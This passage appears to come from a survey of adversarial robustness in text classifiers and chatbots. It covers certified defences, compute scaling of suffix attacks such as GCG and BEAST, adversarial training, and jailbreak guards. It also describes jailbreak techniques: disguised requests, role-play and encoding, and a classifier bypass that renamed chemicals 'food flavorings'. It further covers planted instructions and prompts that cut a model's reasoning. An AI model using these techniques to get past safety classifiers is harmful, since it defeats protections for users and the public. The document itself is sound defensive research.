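Suppose 90% of the copies of the original text vote correctly. With five altered words, $\Delta$ is 39.4%, so at least 50.6% of the votes remain correct and the prediction is safe. With six, the guaranteed share drops to 44.4% and the proof fails. The text's certified radius, the largest number of altered words that a proof covers, is therefore five. The radius is three words if 80% of the copies vote correctly, and one word if 60% do.

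Even a unanimous vote gives a certified radius of only six words, because once seven are altered, most copies show at least one of them. With four words visible per copy, no text of this length can be certified against the 13 changes that Li and colleagues allow their attackers. Showing only two words per copy would raise the maximum to 12 changes, but the classifier would then have to recognise the topic from two words.

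The defender rarely classifies every possible copy. Zeng and colleagues classify 5,000 random ones and compute a lower limit for $p$ that holds with 95% confidence. If the classifier labels 4,600 of them correctly, that limit is about 91.4%. There is up to a 5% chance that the limit is too high, in which case the certificate may be wrong.

Zeng and colleagues use a rule that can give a larger radius than the one above. Altered words can take away only votes that were correct, so they multiply $\Delta$ by $\beta$, the share of correct votes among the copies where an altered position is visible. This is valid for a known set of altered words. But they estimate $\beta$ by choosing the altered words at random, find that it is close to $p$, and use $p$ in its place. A real attacker would choose the words that carry the most votes, for which $\beta$ can be higher, so the published radii are approximations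 and not strict proofs. In the 44-word example, the two rules usually differ by no more than one word. With 80% of votes correct, their rule gives a radius of four instead of three.

### Paying for a larger radius

Zeng and colleagues varied the share of masked words, using RoBERTa as the classifier. They report the median radius, which is the largest number of changed words for which at least half of the test texts have a certificate. Misclassified texts count as failures.

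| AG News: words masked | Clean accuracy | Median radius | SST-2: words masked | Clean accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 20% | 92.4% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 50% | 89.3% | 1 |
| 75% | 93.9% | 3 | 70% | 83.3% | 2 |
| 85% | 92.2% | 4 | 80% | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 90% | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | | | |

On AG News, too, the best masking rate depends on how many changed words the operator expects. With 40% of words masked, accuracy starts at 96.2%, and certified accuracy is at least 50% with one changed word but below 50% with two. With 90% masked, accuracy starts five points lower, but certified accuracy stays at 50% or more up to five changed words, so the heavier masking is already better when two words are changed. Masking more than 90% lowers accuracy further without extending that five-word limit.

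Sentiment is much harder to protect in this way. The label of a short review may depend on a single word such as "love", and once the defence masks more than half of the words, most copies no longer contain it. With 90% of the words masked, the classifier did no better than guessing on SST-2. A large radius also wouldn't be desirable for sentiment, because RanMASK's certificate covers every replacement, including replacing "love" with "hate", and a classifier that kept its label after that change would be wrong.

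### Certificates that rely on a synonym list

Two other defences are designed for attackers who can change every word in the text, but only to synonyms on a list that the defender holds. Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which starts from the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, then bounds the network's outputs layer by layer.

A box also contains points that belong to no word. Suppose a word and its two synonyms have the embeddings (1, 3), (2, 1) and (0, 2), and the next layer subtracts the second number from the first. The real results are −2, 1 and −2. The box allows any first number from 0 to 2 and any second number from 1 to 3, so the computed range is −3 to 1, although no word gives −3. Each further layer can make the computed range wider than it needs to be. Jia and colleagues counter this by training the network to keep the bounds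 tight, which makes each pass through the training data take two to four times as long.

The remedy has not been enough for large models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method gave no usable certificate for BERT, because the intervals widen exponentially with the number of layers.

Jia and colleagues considered avoiding the bounds by giving all synonyms the same embedding. But chains of synonyms connected 19,122 of their 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so these words would all have had the same embedding.

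SAFER needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works with BERT. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace every word in each copy with a random choice from a set of related words, and count the votes. If an attacker swaps "film" for "movie", SAFER draws from the set for "movie" instead, but the two sets share most of their members. Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the set of word $i$ and the set of any of its synonyms. When the attacker may change $R$ words, no class can gain or lose more than this share of the votes:

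$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{R} q_i$$

The product runs over the $R$ words with the least overlap. The certificate holds if the correct class leads the runner-up by more than twice the difference between 1 and this product. With an overlap of 99% for every word, ten changes require a lead of 19 percentage points and fifty require 79. Beyond 68 changes, even a unanimous vote is not enough. Ye and colleagues nevertheless certify reviews of about 200 words in which every word may change. This can work because a word without synonyms has an overlap of 100% and so does not increase the required lead. In the synonym lists used by Jia and colleagues, about half of the vocabulary had no synonyms.

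The size of the replacement sets plays the same role as the share of masked words does in RanMASK. Ye and colleagues varied the set size on IMDB with a convolutional network.

| Words per replacement set | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

Larger sets overlap more, so the gap between the two rows shrinks from 23 points to about 2. But SAFER builds its sets from chains of synonyms like those that led from "good" to "terrible", and when the sets are very large, it replaces too many words with unrelated ones. With BERT and sets of 100, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, it was only 24.9% for the convolutional network, still well above the 14.0% Ye and colleagues measured for interval bounds.

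### Insertions, deletions and changes of order

None of these certificates covers an inserted or deleted word, which shifts everything after it. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) adds a different kind of random noise for each type of edit. It protects against substitutions by replacing words with synonyms, favouring the closest ones, and against reordering by shuffling words. For deletions it blanks out words at random, and for insertions it adds random numbers to the embeddings. It also shuffles the whole text for both deletions and insertions.

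The table gives certified accuracy for BERT on 500 IMDB reviews at three levels of noise. Undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 91.5%.

| Noise | Synonyms | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Medium | 83.6% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| High | 78.8% | 91.8% | 84.0% | 89.2% |

These percentages look better than they are because they are not measured at a fixed radius. Zhang and colleagues certify a text whenever its leading class wins more than half of the noisy copies, even if the certified radius is very small. They find that certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero beyond a threshold. Adding more noise raises that threshold but lowers certified accuracy at the smallest radii.

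The unit of the radius depends on the type of edit. For synonyms, the radius is a sum of ranks, where replacing a word with its nearest synonym adds 1 and replacing it with its fourth-nearest adds 4. If 95% of the copies vote for the correct class and 5% for the runner-up, the formula gives a radius of 23 at low noise and 115 at high noise. In a 44-word text, a radius of 23 would cover replacing about half of the words with their nearest synonyms, and 115 would cover replacing all of them with their second-nearest. For deletions, the radius is the number of words the attacker may remove.

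For reordering, the radius is the total number of places that words move. Moving the first word of a 44-word text to the end gives a total of 86, since that word moves 43 places and the other 43 words move one place each. This distance hardly matters at high noise, because the defence shuffles the whole text and the vote no longer depends on the order. Accuracy barely falls, so BERT evidently needs little information about word order to classify these reviews.

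The insertion certificate protects against far fewer insertions than its name suggests. Its radius is a distance between embeddings. A radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions when the attacker picks from the five words closest to the one displaced, but only about 11% when the attacker picks from the closest fifty. If the attacker inserts the most damaging word available, the change will usually fall outside the certified radius.

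The noise for insertions can also cover the other three types of edit, which helps a defender who doesn't know which type to expect, but it lowers accuracy somewhat. On texts that TextFooler had already edited to fool undefended models, it certified 78.1% on average, compared with 88.0% for the noise designed for synonyms.

Edit distance is a more natural unit for mixed edits. Zhang and colleagues cite RS-Del, a 2023 method that randomly deletes parts of the input to certify predictions against changes within a given edit distance, and that has been applied to malware detection. The reasoning is similar to that for masking. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion, a single inserted word is missing from 90% of the copies and five inserted words are all missing from 59%, and the text left in those copies could equally have come from the original. *RobustMask* (2025) has since applied random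 masking beyond classification, to certify models that rank documents.

The main certificates compare as follows.

| | Interval bounds | SAFER | RanMASK | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits covered | Synonyms, any number | Synonyms, any number | Any replacement, few words | Synonyms, reordering, insertion, deletion |
| Assumes a known synonym list | Yes | Yes | No | For synonyms only |
| Certified accuracy | 74.2% (IMDB, small network) | 87.35% (IMDB, BERT) | At least 50% at five words (AG News, RoBERTa) | 89.6% for synonyms at no fixed radius (IMDB, BERT) |
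| Clean accuracy | Falls from 89% to 81% | Falls from 91% to no less than 87.35% | 96.2% with 40% masked, 91.1% with 90% | Falls by about 1 point at most, on average, at the best noise level |
| Work to certify | 5 seconds for 1,000 texts | Many copies per text | 5,000 copies per text | 100,000 copies per text |

### Certified and measured accuracy side by side

Jia and colleagues report both figures for the same networks and the same synonym lists, so the true value must lie between them.

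| Training on IMDB | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under a genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly reworded reviews | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Robust, with interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the robust network, the two figures differ by less than a point, and no attack that keeps to the lists can push its accuracy below 74.2% on these reviews. For the network trained on reworded reviews, the figures are so far apart that its worst-case accuracy remains largely unknown. A better attack might bring it close to zero, or the bounds might be too loose for a network that wasn't trained to keep them tight. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

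A certificate covers only the kinds and number of changes it assumes. SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB is 87.35%, but its accuracy under TextFooler was 39.5% in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. The attacks in that benchmark used their own synonym lists, and the tested version of SAFER averaged logits instead of counting votes, so the certificate didn't apply. RanMASK's certificate doesn't depend on a synonym list, but it covers only a small number of changed words. With 90% of words masked, RanMASK certifies at least half of the AG News texts against five changed words, yet its accuracy under BERT-Attack was 41.1%. Some of the texts misclassified under attack must have had more than five changed words, unless the approximation in Zeng and colleagues' rule had certified them wrongly.

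Comparing two versions of a defence by measured accuracy can also favour the one without a guarantee. When the masked copies vote, RanMASK scores higher under TextFooler with 5% of words masked than with 90%. But with 5% masked, a single altered word is visible in about 95% of the copies, so no certificate is possible even for one word, and only the 90% version has a guarantee.

The measured accuracy of Sample Shielding, a defence without a certificate, depends heavily on the test procedure. In *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) classify random samples that each contain 30% of a text's words, then take a vote across the samples. They ran TextFooler against a copy of BERT with this defence in place. Accuracy was 48% on AG News and 18% on IMDB when measured as the attack finished, but 81% and 80% when they submitted the altered texts to the same defended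 classifier again, with fresh random samples. The attack stops the first time the vote gives a wrong class, and a new set of samples often reverses a narrow result. An attacker who kept editing until the wrong class had a comfortable majority would probably do better. The masking calculation gives an idea of what the defence could guarantee. With 13 of 44 words visible, 51% of the samples contain at least one of two altered words, which could be enough to overturn even a unanimous vote, so the guarantee would cover only one altered word.

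## What happens when attacker and defender both spend more computing power?

The number of words changed and the number of queries made are poor measures of how much computation an attack uses. One query to a classifier with ten billion parameters takes about a thousand times as much computation as one query to a classifier with ten million. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) therefore measured both attack and defence in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and compared classifiers of very different sizes.

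Howe and colleagues built the classifiers from two families of language models. Pythia is a research family whose models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), and Qwen2.5 is a newer and more capable family. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs class scores, then trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task. The Pythia classifiers range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and the Qwen2.5 classifiers from 0.5 to 14 billion, compared with about 110 million for BERT.

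The models were tested on six tasks. Spam and IMDB are ordinary text classification tasks. In Helpful and Harmless, the classifier reads two conversations with an AI assistant and picks the one where the assistant behaves better. PasswordMatch asks whether two passwords are identical, and WordLength asks which of two words is longer. Qwen2.5 was not tested on PasswordMatch or WordLength. Every model classified more than 85% of clean texts correctly on each task it was tested on, except Helpful and Harmless, where none reached 75%.

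All three attacks leave the original text alone and add tokens to the end, so limits on word edits don't apply to them.

- RandomToken adds ten random tokens, and draws ten new ones each time until the classifier errs or the budget runs out.
- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) starts with ten arbitrary tokens, uses the classifier's gradients to find promising replacements, and keeps the best of 128 candidates in each round.
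- BEAST builds a suffix of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most damaging versions at each step. It needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients.

One attacked email ended with "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" and more nonsense. A suffix like this rarely changes the correct label. In PasswordMatch and WordLength, the classifier's instructions are to ignore anything after the second item. Howe and colleagues checked samples from the other tasks by hand.

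Such gibberish can be hard to filter out. Howe and colleagues tried a filter that measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Attacking 21 texts with BEAST raised average unpredictability in only nine. Ordinary texts also varied so much in unpredictability that any threshold would have missed many attacks or flagged many harmless texts. Howe and colleagues report no such check for GCG, whose suffixes may be easier to spot.

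### Compute as a scale of attack strength

A model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ operations per token to process a text, and another $4N$ to compute gradients. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ operations. Pythia was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, which took about $1.8 \times 10^{12} \times N$ operations.

Each round of GCG costs about as much as processing the text 131 times, 128 for the candidates and three for the gradient. For a text of 200 tokens, that is

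$$131 \times 2N \times 200 \approx 52{,}000N$$

or about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of the pretraining cost. $N$ cancels out, so a fixed number of rounds costs the same share of pretraining for every Pythia model. Howe and colleagues mostly report attack compute as this share, which lets them compare a small classifier with one over a thousand times larger.

### Size alone is an unreliable defence

On IMDB, ten rounds of GCG succeeded on almost 100% of the texts that the smallest Pythia classifier had classified correctly before the attack, but on less than 20% for the largest. On Spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on WordLength. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam.

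Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 as a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests, and in that setting robustness rose steadily with size. But unlike the classifiers, these chatbots had already been through safety training.

More compute helped the attacker far more predictably. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the compute spent, the results roughly follow

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

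where $a$ and $b$ depend on the classifier, the task and the attack. Suppose $a$ is 1 and an attack succeeds on 1% of texts. Ten times the compute would raise that to about 9%, a hundred times to 50% and a thousand times to 91%. An attack that looks harmless at one budget can thus become serious at a budget an attacker could still afford. Larger classifiers often had a smaller $a$, so extra compute gained the attacker less, but BEAST on Spam went the other way in both families.

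### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against the attacks, using Pythia models of up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion. In each round, they attacked the current classifier, added 200 attacked texts to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. They also increased the attack from 8 iterations of GCG to 64 over the course of training, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped finding errors.

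On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size, and accuracy on clean texts usually held steady or improved. The training also used little compute compared with pretraining. On Spam, a GCG attack using 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

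Larger classifiers needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute, because each example takes more compute to find and train on. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) quantified this in a preregistered reanalysis of the published Pythia data. The number of training examples needed to bring GCG's success rate on Spam down to 10% fell as $N^{-0.42}$, where $N$ is classifier size, while the compute needed rose as $N^{0.60}$. A classifier ten times larger would therefore need about 0.4 times as many examples and four times as much compute. As a share of pretraining compute, the compute needed for the defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for one with 2.6 billion parameters.

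The exponent of 0.60 has a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78, and it may be too low. Howe and colleagues gave smaller models more rounds of training and raised the attack strength more slowly for them. Canale points out that this probably inflated the compute figures for the small models, which would make compute appear to rise more slowly with model size than it does. Only the four smallest models had the same schedule, and four are too few to test this. Their exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

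### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

A defender rarely knows which attack will come, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers against attacks they had not trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 rounds | GCG, 128 rounds | Protection carried over at every size |
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker attack | Protection carried over at every size |
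| RandomToken | GCG | Small classifiers gained some protection, large ones less |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG inserted 90% of the way through | Large classifiers kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start of the text | No size was reliably protected |

Training on a weak attack gave little protection against a strong one. Training small Pythia classifiers on RandomToken cut GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models had learned to distrust odd endings, a simple lesson that helped larger models less. In Canale's data, GCG's success rate never fell to 10% on any of four tasks, however much RandomToken training the classifiers received. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

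The two tests with moved tokens used the same attack as in training and changed only the tokens' position. Large classifiers resisted the attack after a small move but not after a move to the start of the text, so they had probably learned, in part, where the tokens usually appear. How much size helped also varied with the task. On Spam, even the smallest Qwen2.5 classifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, kept its protection when tokens were inserted late in the text, but on the harder Harmless task it did not. The results for tokens at the start are also the least certain, because that test was so demanding to run that Howe and colleagues did only one training run per size. All these attacks insert tokens, so they don't show whether protection carries over between synonyms and misspellings.

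### Who gains when both sides spend more?

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute $A$ an attacker needs, per text, for a 2% success rate after a defender has spent $D$ on adversarial training. They plotted $A$ against $D$ on logarithmic axes, where a straight line with slope $s$ means

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

for some constant $c$. At a slope of 1, a defender who spends a hundred times as much forces the attacker to do the same. At a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only $100^{0.5}$, or ten, times as much. Suppose the defender starts by spending 0.01% of pretraining compute and the attacker needs 0.0001%, a ratio of 100 to 1. If the defender raises spending to 1%, the attacker needs 0.001%, and the ratio is now 1,000 to 1. The classifier has become harder to attack, but each further gain costs the defender more than it costs the attacker.

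The slope was below 1 at every size tested, so attackers gained when both sides doubled their compute. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attacker inserted the tokens late in the text instead of at the end.

The constant $c$ also matters. For larger classifiers, the lines lay further up and to the left, meaning that the attack needed more computing power for a given amount used on defence. If the lines keep moving this way as models grow, attacking a large enough classifier would take more computing power than defending it, even with a slope below 1. Howe and colleagues therefore think defenders might have the advantage in the long run.

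This extrapolation assumes that the trend continues well beyond 12 billion parameters and that nobody finds an attack that needs much less computing power. It also assumes that the attacker has to search on the large classifier itself, not a small substitute, and that the defender has trained on roughly the right attack. The transfer tests give reason to doubt that last assumption. But Howe and colleagues note that GCG uses a lot of computing power to produce training examples, and that methods which shift embeddings directly, such as PGD and FreeLB, might move the slopes in the defender's favour.

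A defender also uses compute on adversarial training only once, whereas a spammer who runs GCG separately on each message uses compute every time. The spammer would need much less if one suffix worked on many messages, which Howe and colleagues did not test.

### Expensive attacks and cheap ones

An attacker can choose whichever working method needs the least compute, and larger models may be no better at resisting that method. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute needed to get Qwen2.5 chatbots to answer harmful requests. It compared GCG with an attack that picks at random from eight ready-made disguises, such as role-play or encoding the request. The table shows the average compute, in trillions of operations, at which half the requests had succeeded.

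| Parameters | Compute needed: GCG | Compute needed: disguises | Success within ten queries: GCG | Success within ten queries: disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the computing power needed for GCG rose 20 times, while that needed for the disguises rose only 2.8 times. The rise for GCG came mostly from the size of the largest model, which has about 15 times as many parameters. Each step of the attack therefore took about 15 times as much computing power, while the number of steps needed hardly changed. Ehghaghi and colleagues also built suffixes on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and tried them on a newer model with 8 billion parameters. The suffixes worked on 15% of requests and took a fraction of the computing power that a direct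 attack would have needed. These models write answers rather than classify texts, but someone attacking a classifier can make the same choices.

Recent results for other models that label, score or rank text are mixed on whether larger models are more robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers reward models, which score how good a chatbot's answer is. Of the versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion version was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often as size increased. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) covers models that find documents for a search query, and there larger models were more robust. On one dataset, the success rate of planted documents fell from 25.1% to 11.0% as model size increased from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

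A larger model also did better in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026). The researchers disguised mathematics problems at three levels, for example by adding programming vocabulary, and asked two OpenAI models to classify each one by type of request. GPT-5-Nano, the smaller model, got 93%, 64% and 34% right as the disguise got heavier, while GPT-5 got 98%, 98% and 64%. The texts were fixed in advance, so these scores don't measure how well either model would do against an attacker who adapts to its answers. The accuracy of small classifiers trained on top of other language models fell sharply on the same texts, apparently because the added vocabulary pushed the problems towards the programming class.

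### Spending the defender's compute well

Many AI companies now place classifiers in front of their chatbots to catch harmful requests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares four of these guards on requests designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The smallest guard, with 86 million parameters, reduced attack success by 54.0%, and the largest, with 20 billion, reduced it by 70.1%. Of the two guards with 7 billion parameters, one reduced it by 79.9% and the other by only 19.2%, so design mattered more than size. Using all four together reduced attack success by 95.4%, but also lowered the chatbot's usefulness by 11.5%, compared with 0.8% for the smallest guard alone.

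*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic made its classifiers stronger while using less computing power. The older system had one classifier for the user's request and another for the chatbot's answer. Attackers got past it by making the request and the answer each look harmless alone, for instance by telling the chatbot to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". The replacement reads the answer together with the request, and this change required about 50% more computing power.

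Paid testers then tried to extract dangerous information about weapons. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the difference could be chance, because at the old rate they would have found only about four in 226,000 queries.

The next version saved compute by using two stages. A small classifier checks every conversation and passes about 10% to a larger one that uses three times as much compute. This takes $\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{10}$, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. Together with newer models and other savings, the two-stage design cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Testers found 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries. At the oldest system's rate they would have found about 11, although the two tests used different questions and rewards.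 Experts outside the bounty programme found a general way past this version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the chatbot already produces while writing its answer. This version uses a fortieth as much computing power as the single classifier that reads request and answer together, and it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Over these versions, robustness improved while computing power fell, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the classifiers' inputs and used the classifier that needs more computing power only for suspicious cases.

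### Does thinking longer help?

A defender can also spend more compute each time the model is used. RanMASK and SAFER do this by classifying many copies of a text. Reasoning models can do it by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before they answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, without training them on any of the attacks.

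In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer wrongly. For a fixed amount of effort, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
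|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning doubled the work needed for an attack, but the three middle levels were about equal. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts.

Longer reasoning helped little when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker that could rephrase harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing the obvious bad intent until it was debatable whether an answer broke any rule. Moderation classifiers face many such borderline cases. Zaremba and colleagues also found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool. But at most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than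 in typical cases, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split in open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by stopping it at a set point or adding the word "Wait" to prolong it. QwQ-32B ignored 35% of the instructions planted in its input with 100 tokens of reasoning, and about 75% with 16,000. Extra reasoning made almost no difference when models had to recognise and refuse harmful requests, a task closer to classification. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of these requests at every length.

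Longer reasoning can be a liability if the attacker can read it. If each token has a small chance $p$ of revealing something harmful, the chance that $L$ tokens reveal it at least once is $1-(1-p)^L$. With $p$ at 0.01%, this chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues counted a planted instruction surfacing anywhere in the reasoning as a failure, one model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. A classifier that returns only a label avoids this problem.

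Zaremba and colleagues came closest to testing a classifier in their work with images, where the gain was modest. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that, on pictures altered to fool a different model, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning. They argue that extra computation mainly helps models that are already fairly robust, because a model has to read the altered input correctly before it can reason about it. They told models that read both images and text to ignore any writing in a picture, while an attacker with access to the gradients altered the picture. This instruction made the attack much harder against a model with extensive adversarial training, made almost no difference with lighter training, and failed to stop the attack on a model with none.

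Reasoning may also be unnecessary for ordinary moderation. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a small classifier from the BERT family matched a much larger guard model that generates reasoning before its verdict. The small classifier also stayed accurate when many of its training labels were wrong, but robustness to wrong labels is different from robustness to an attacker who edits the text.

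## Does a defence built against one attack hold against another?

Robustness transfer is the protection a defence gives against attacks or data it wasn't built for. The simplest way to measure it is to train a classifier on texts generated by one attack and then test it against other attacks.

### Training on misspellings

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and on copies with words misspelled by DeepWordBug. The table compares this classifier with others trained on the same reviews. The high-temperature classifiers were trained at a temperature of 200, and their scores were measured after calibration. All figures are percentages.

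| Training | Clean accuracy | DeepWordBug | PWWS | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 20.1 | 20.4 | 17.8 | 31.4 |
| With DeepWordBug texts | 87.1 | 37.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 | 34.7 |
| PGD | 88.2 | 26.1 | 26.7 | 19.9 | 33.7 |
| High temperature | 87.6 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| High temperature with DeepWordBug texts | 87.1 | 36.4 | 31.4 | 26.9 | 37.0 |

Training on DeepWordBug texts raised accuracy by 17 points under DeepWordBug but by only 3 to 6 points under the three attacks that replace words, probably because the classifier mostly learned to cope with misspellings. PGD, which needs no attacked texts, did about as well against those three attacks.

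High-temperature training used no attacked texts, but it scored within about two points of the augmented classifier under DeepWordBug and did better under PWWS and TextFooler. Adding the DeepWordBug texts to high-temperature training changed each score by little more than a point. The high-temperature scores have error margins of up to 4.7 points, so it is uncertain which of the two methods does better under DeepWordBug.

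A single attack may be more useful for tuning a defence than for supplying training examples. Raina and colleagues found that, on each dataset, accuracy under all four attacks peaked at similar training temperatures. A developer with only one attack could use it to choose the temperature and expect that temperature to suit the others.

### The same attack with a different thesaurus

A defence can protect less well even when the attacker's method stays the same. SAFER, DNE and ASCC all train on synonyms, so Li and colleagues tested them with synonym lists that differed from the attacker's. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy under attack on AG News.

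| Defence | TextFooler, shared list | TextFooler, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |

Undefended BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler. SAFER raised that score by 27.5 points with the attacker's list and by 12.7 points without it. DNE and ASCC also lost more than half of their gain without the list.

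The two synonym lists were fairly similar. The attackers used the embedding table adjusted to bring synonyms together, while the defenders used ordinary embeddings. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers', and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. Li and colleagues don't report the share of the attackers' synonyms that appeared in the defenders' list, which would be more informative because a defender needs to know how many of the attacker's replacements the training covered.

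They recommend that researchers assume the defender can't see the attacker's list, although a test with a shared list still shows how well a method works under ideal conditions.

### Models that rank texts

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests transfer more broadly, though on models that rank texts rather than classify them. It covers retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search query, rerankers, which put the best of those passages in order, and reward models, which score chatbot answers. An attack succeeds if an edited irrelevant passage ranks first or, for reward models, if an edited bad answer outscores a good one.

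The researchers trained the models on two kinds of edit. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words. Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens with others that should raise the score. For each training text $x$, they made an edited copy $x'$ and added a penalty to the loss if the copy's score $s(x')$ was higher than the original's:

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

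The weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. The table shows attack success at the highest strength, with the average number of edit steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps, the maximum allowed.

| Model | Attack | No such training | Trained on simple edits | Trained on gradient-guided swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Simple edits | 99.7% (63) | 78.0% (263) | 99.0% (76) |
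| Retriever | Gradient-guided swaps | 100% (16) | 100% (24) | 100% (22) |
| Reranker | Simple edits | 94.2% (122) | 30.2% (450) | 85.2% (204) |
| Reranker | Gradient-guided swaps | 97.9% (62) | 92.1% (168) | 89.0% (188) |
| Reward model | Simple edits | 93.3% (98) | 29.7% (408) | 30.3% (403) |
| Reward model | Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% (94) | 70.0% (281) | 42.0% (382) |

For retrievers, training on simple edits cut the success rate of those edits from 99.7% to 78.0% but left gradient-guided swaps at 100%. Training on gradient-guided swaps also left them at 100%, so the problem isn't purely a failure of transfer. That training did have a small benefit, as the attacker needed 24 swaps instead of 16.

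The size of the search changed the apparent benefit even more. When the researchers repeated the simple-edit attack on retrievers with at most a sixteenth as many candidate texts, training seemed to cut the success rate from 72.2% to 9.3%. With the larger search, the attack still succeeded 78.0% of the time after training.

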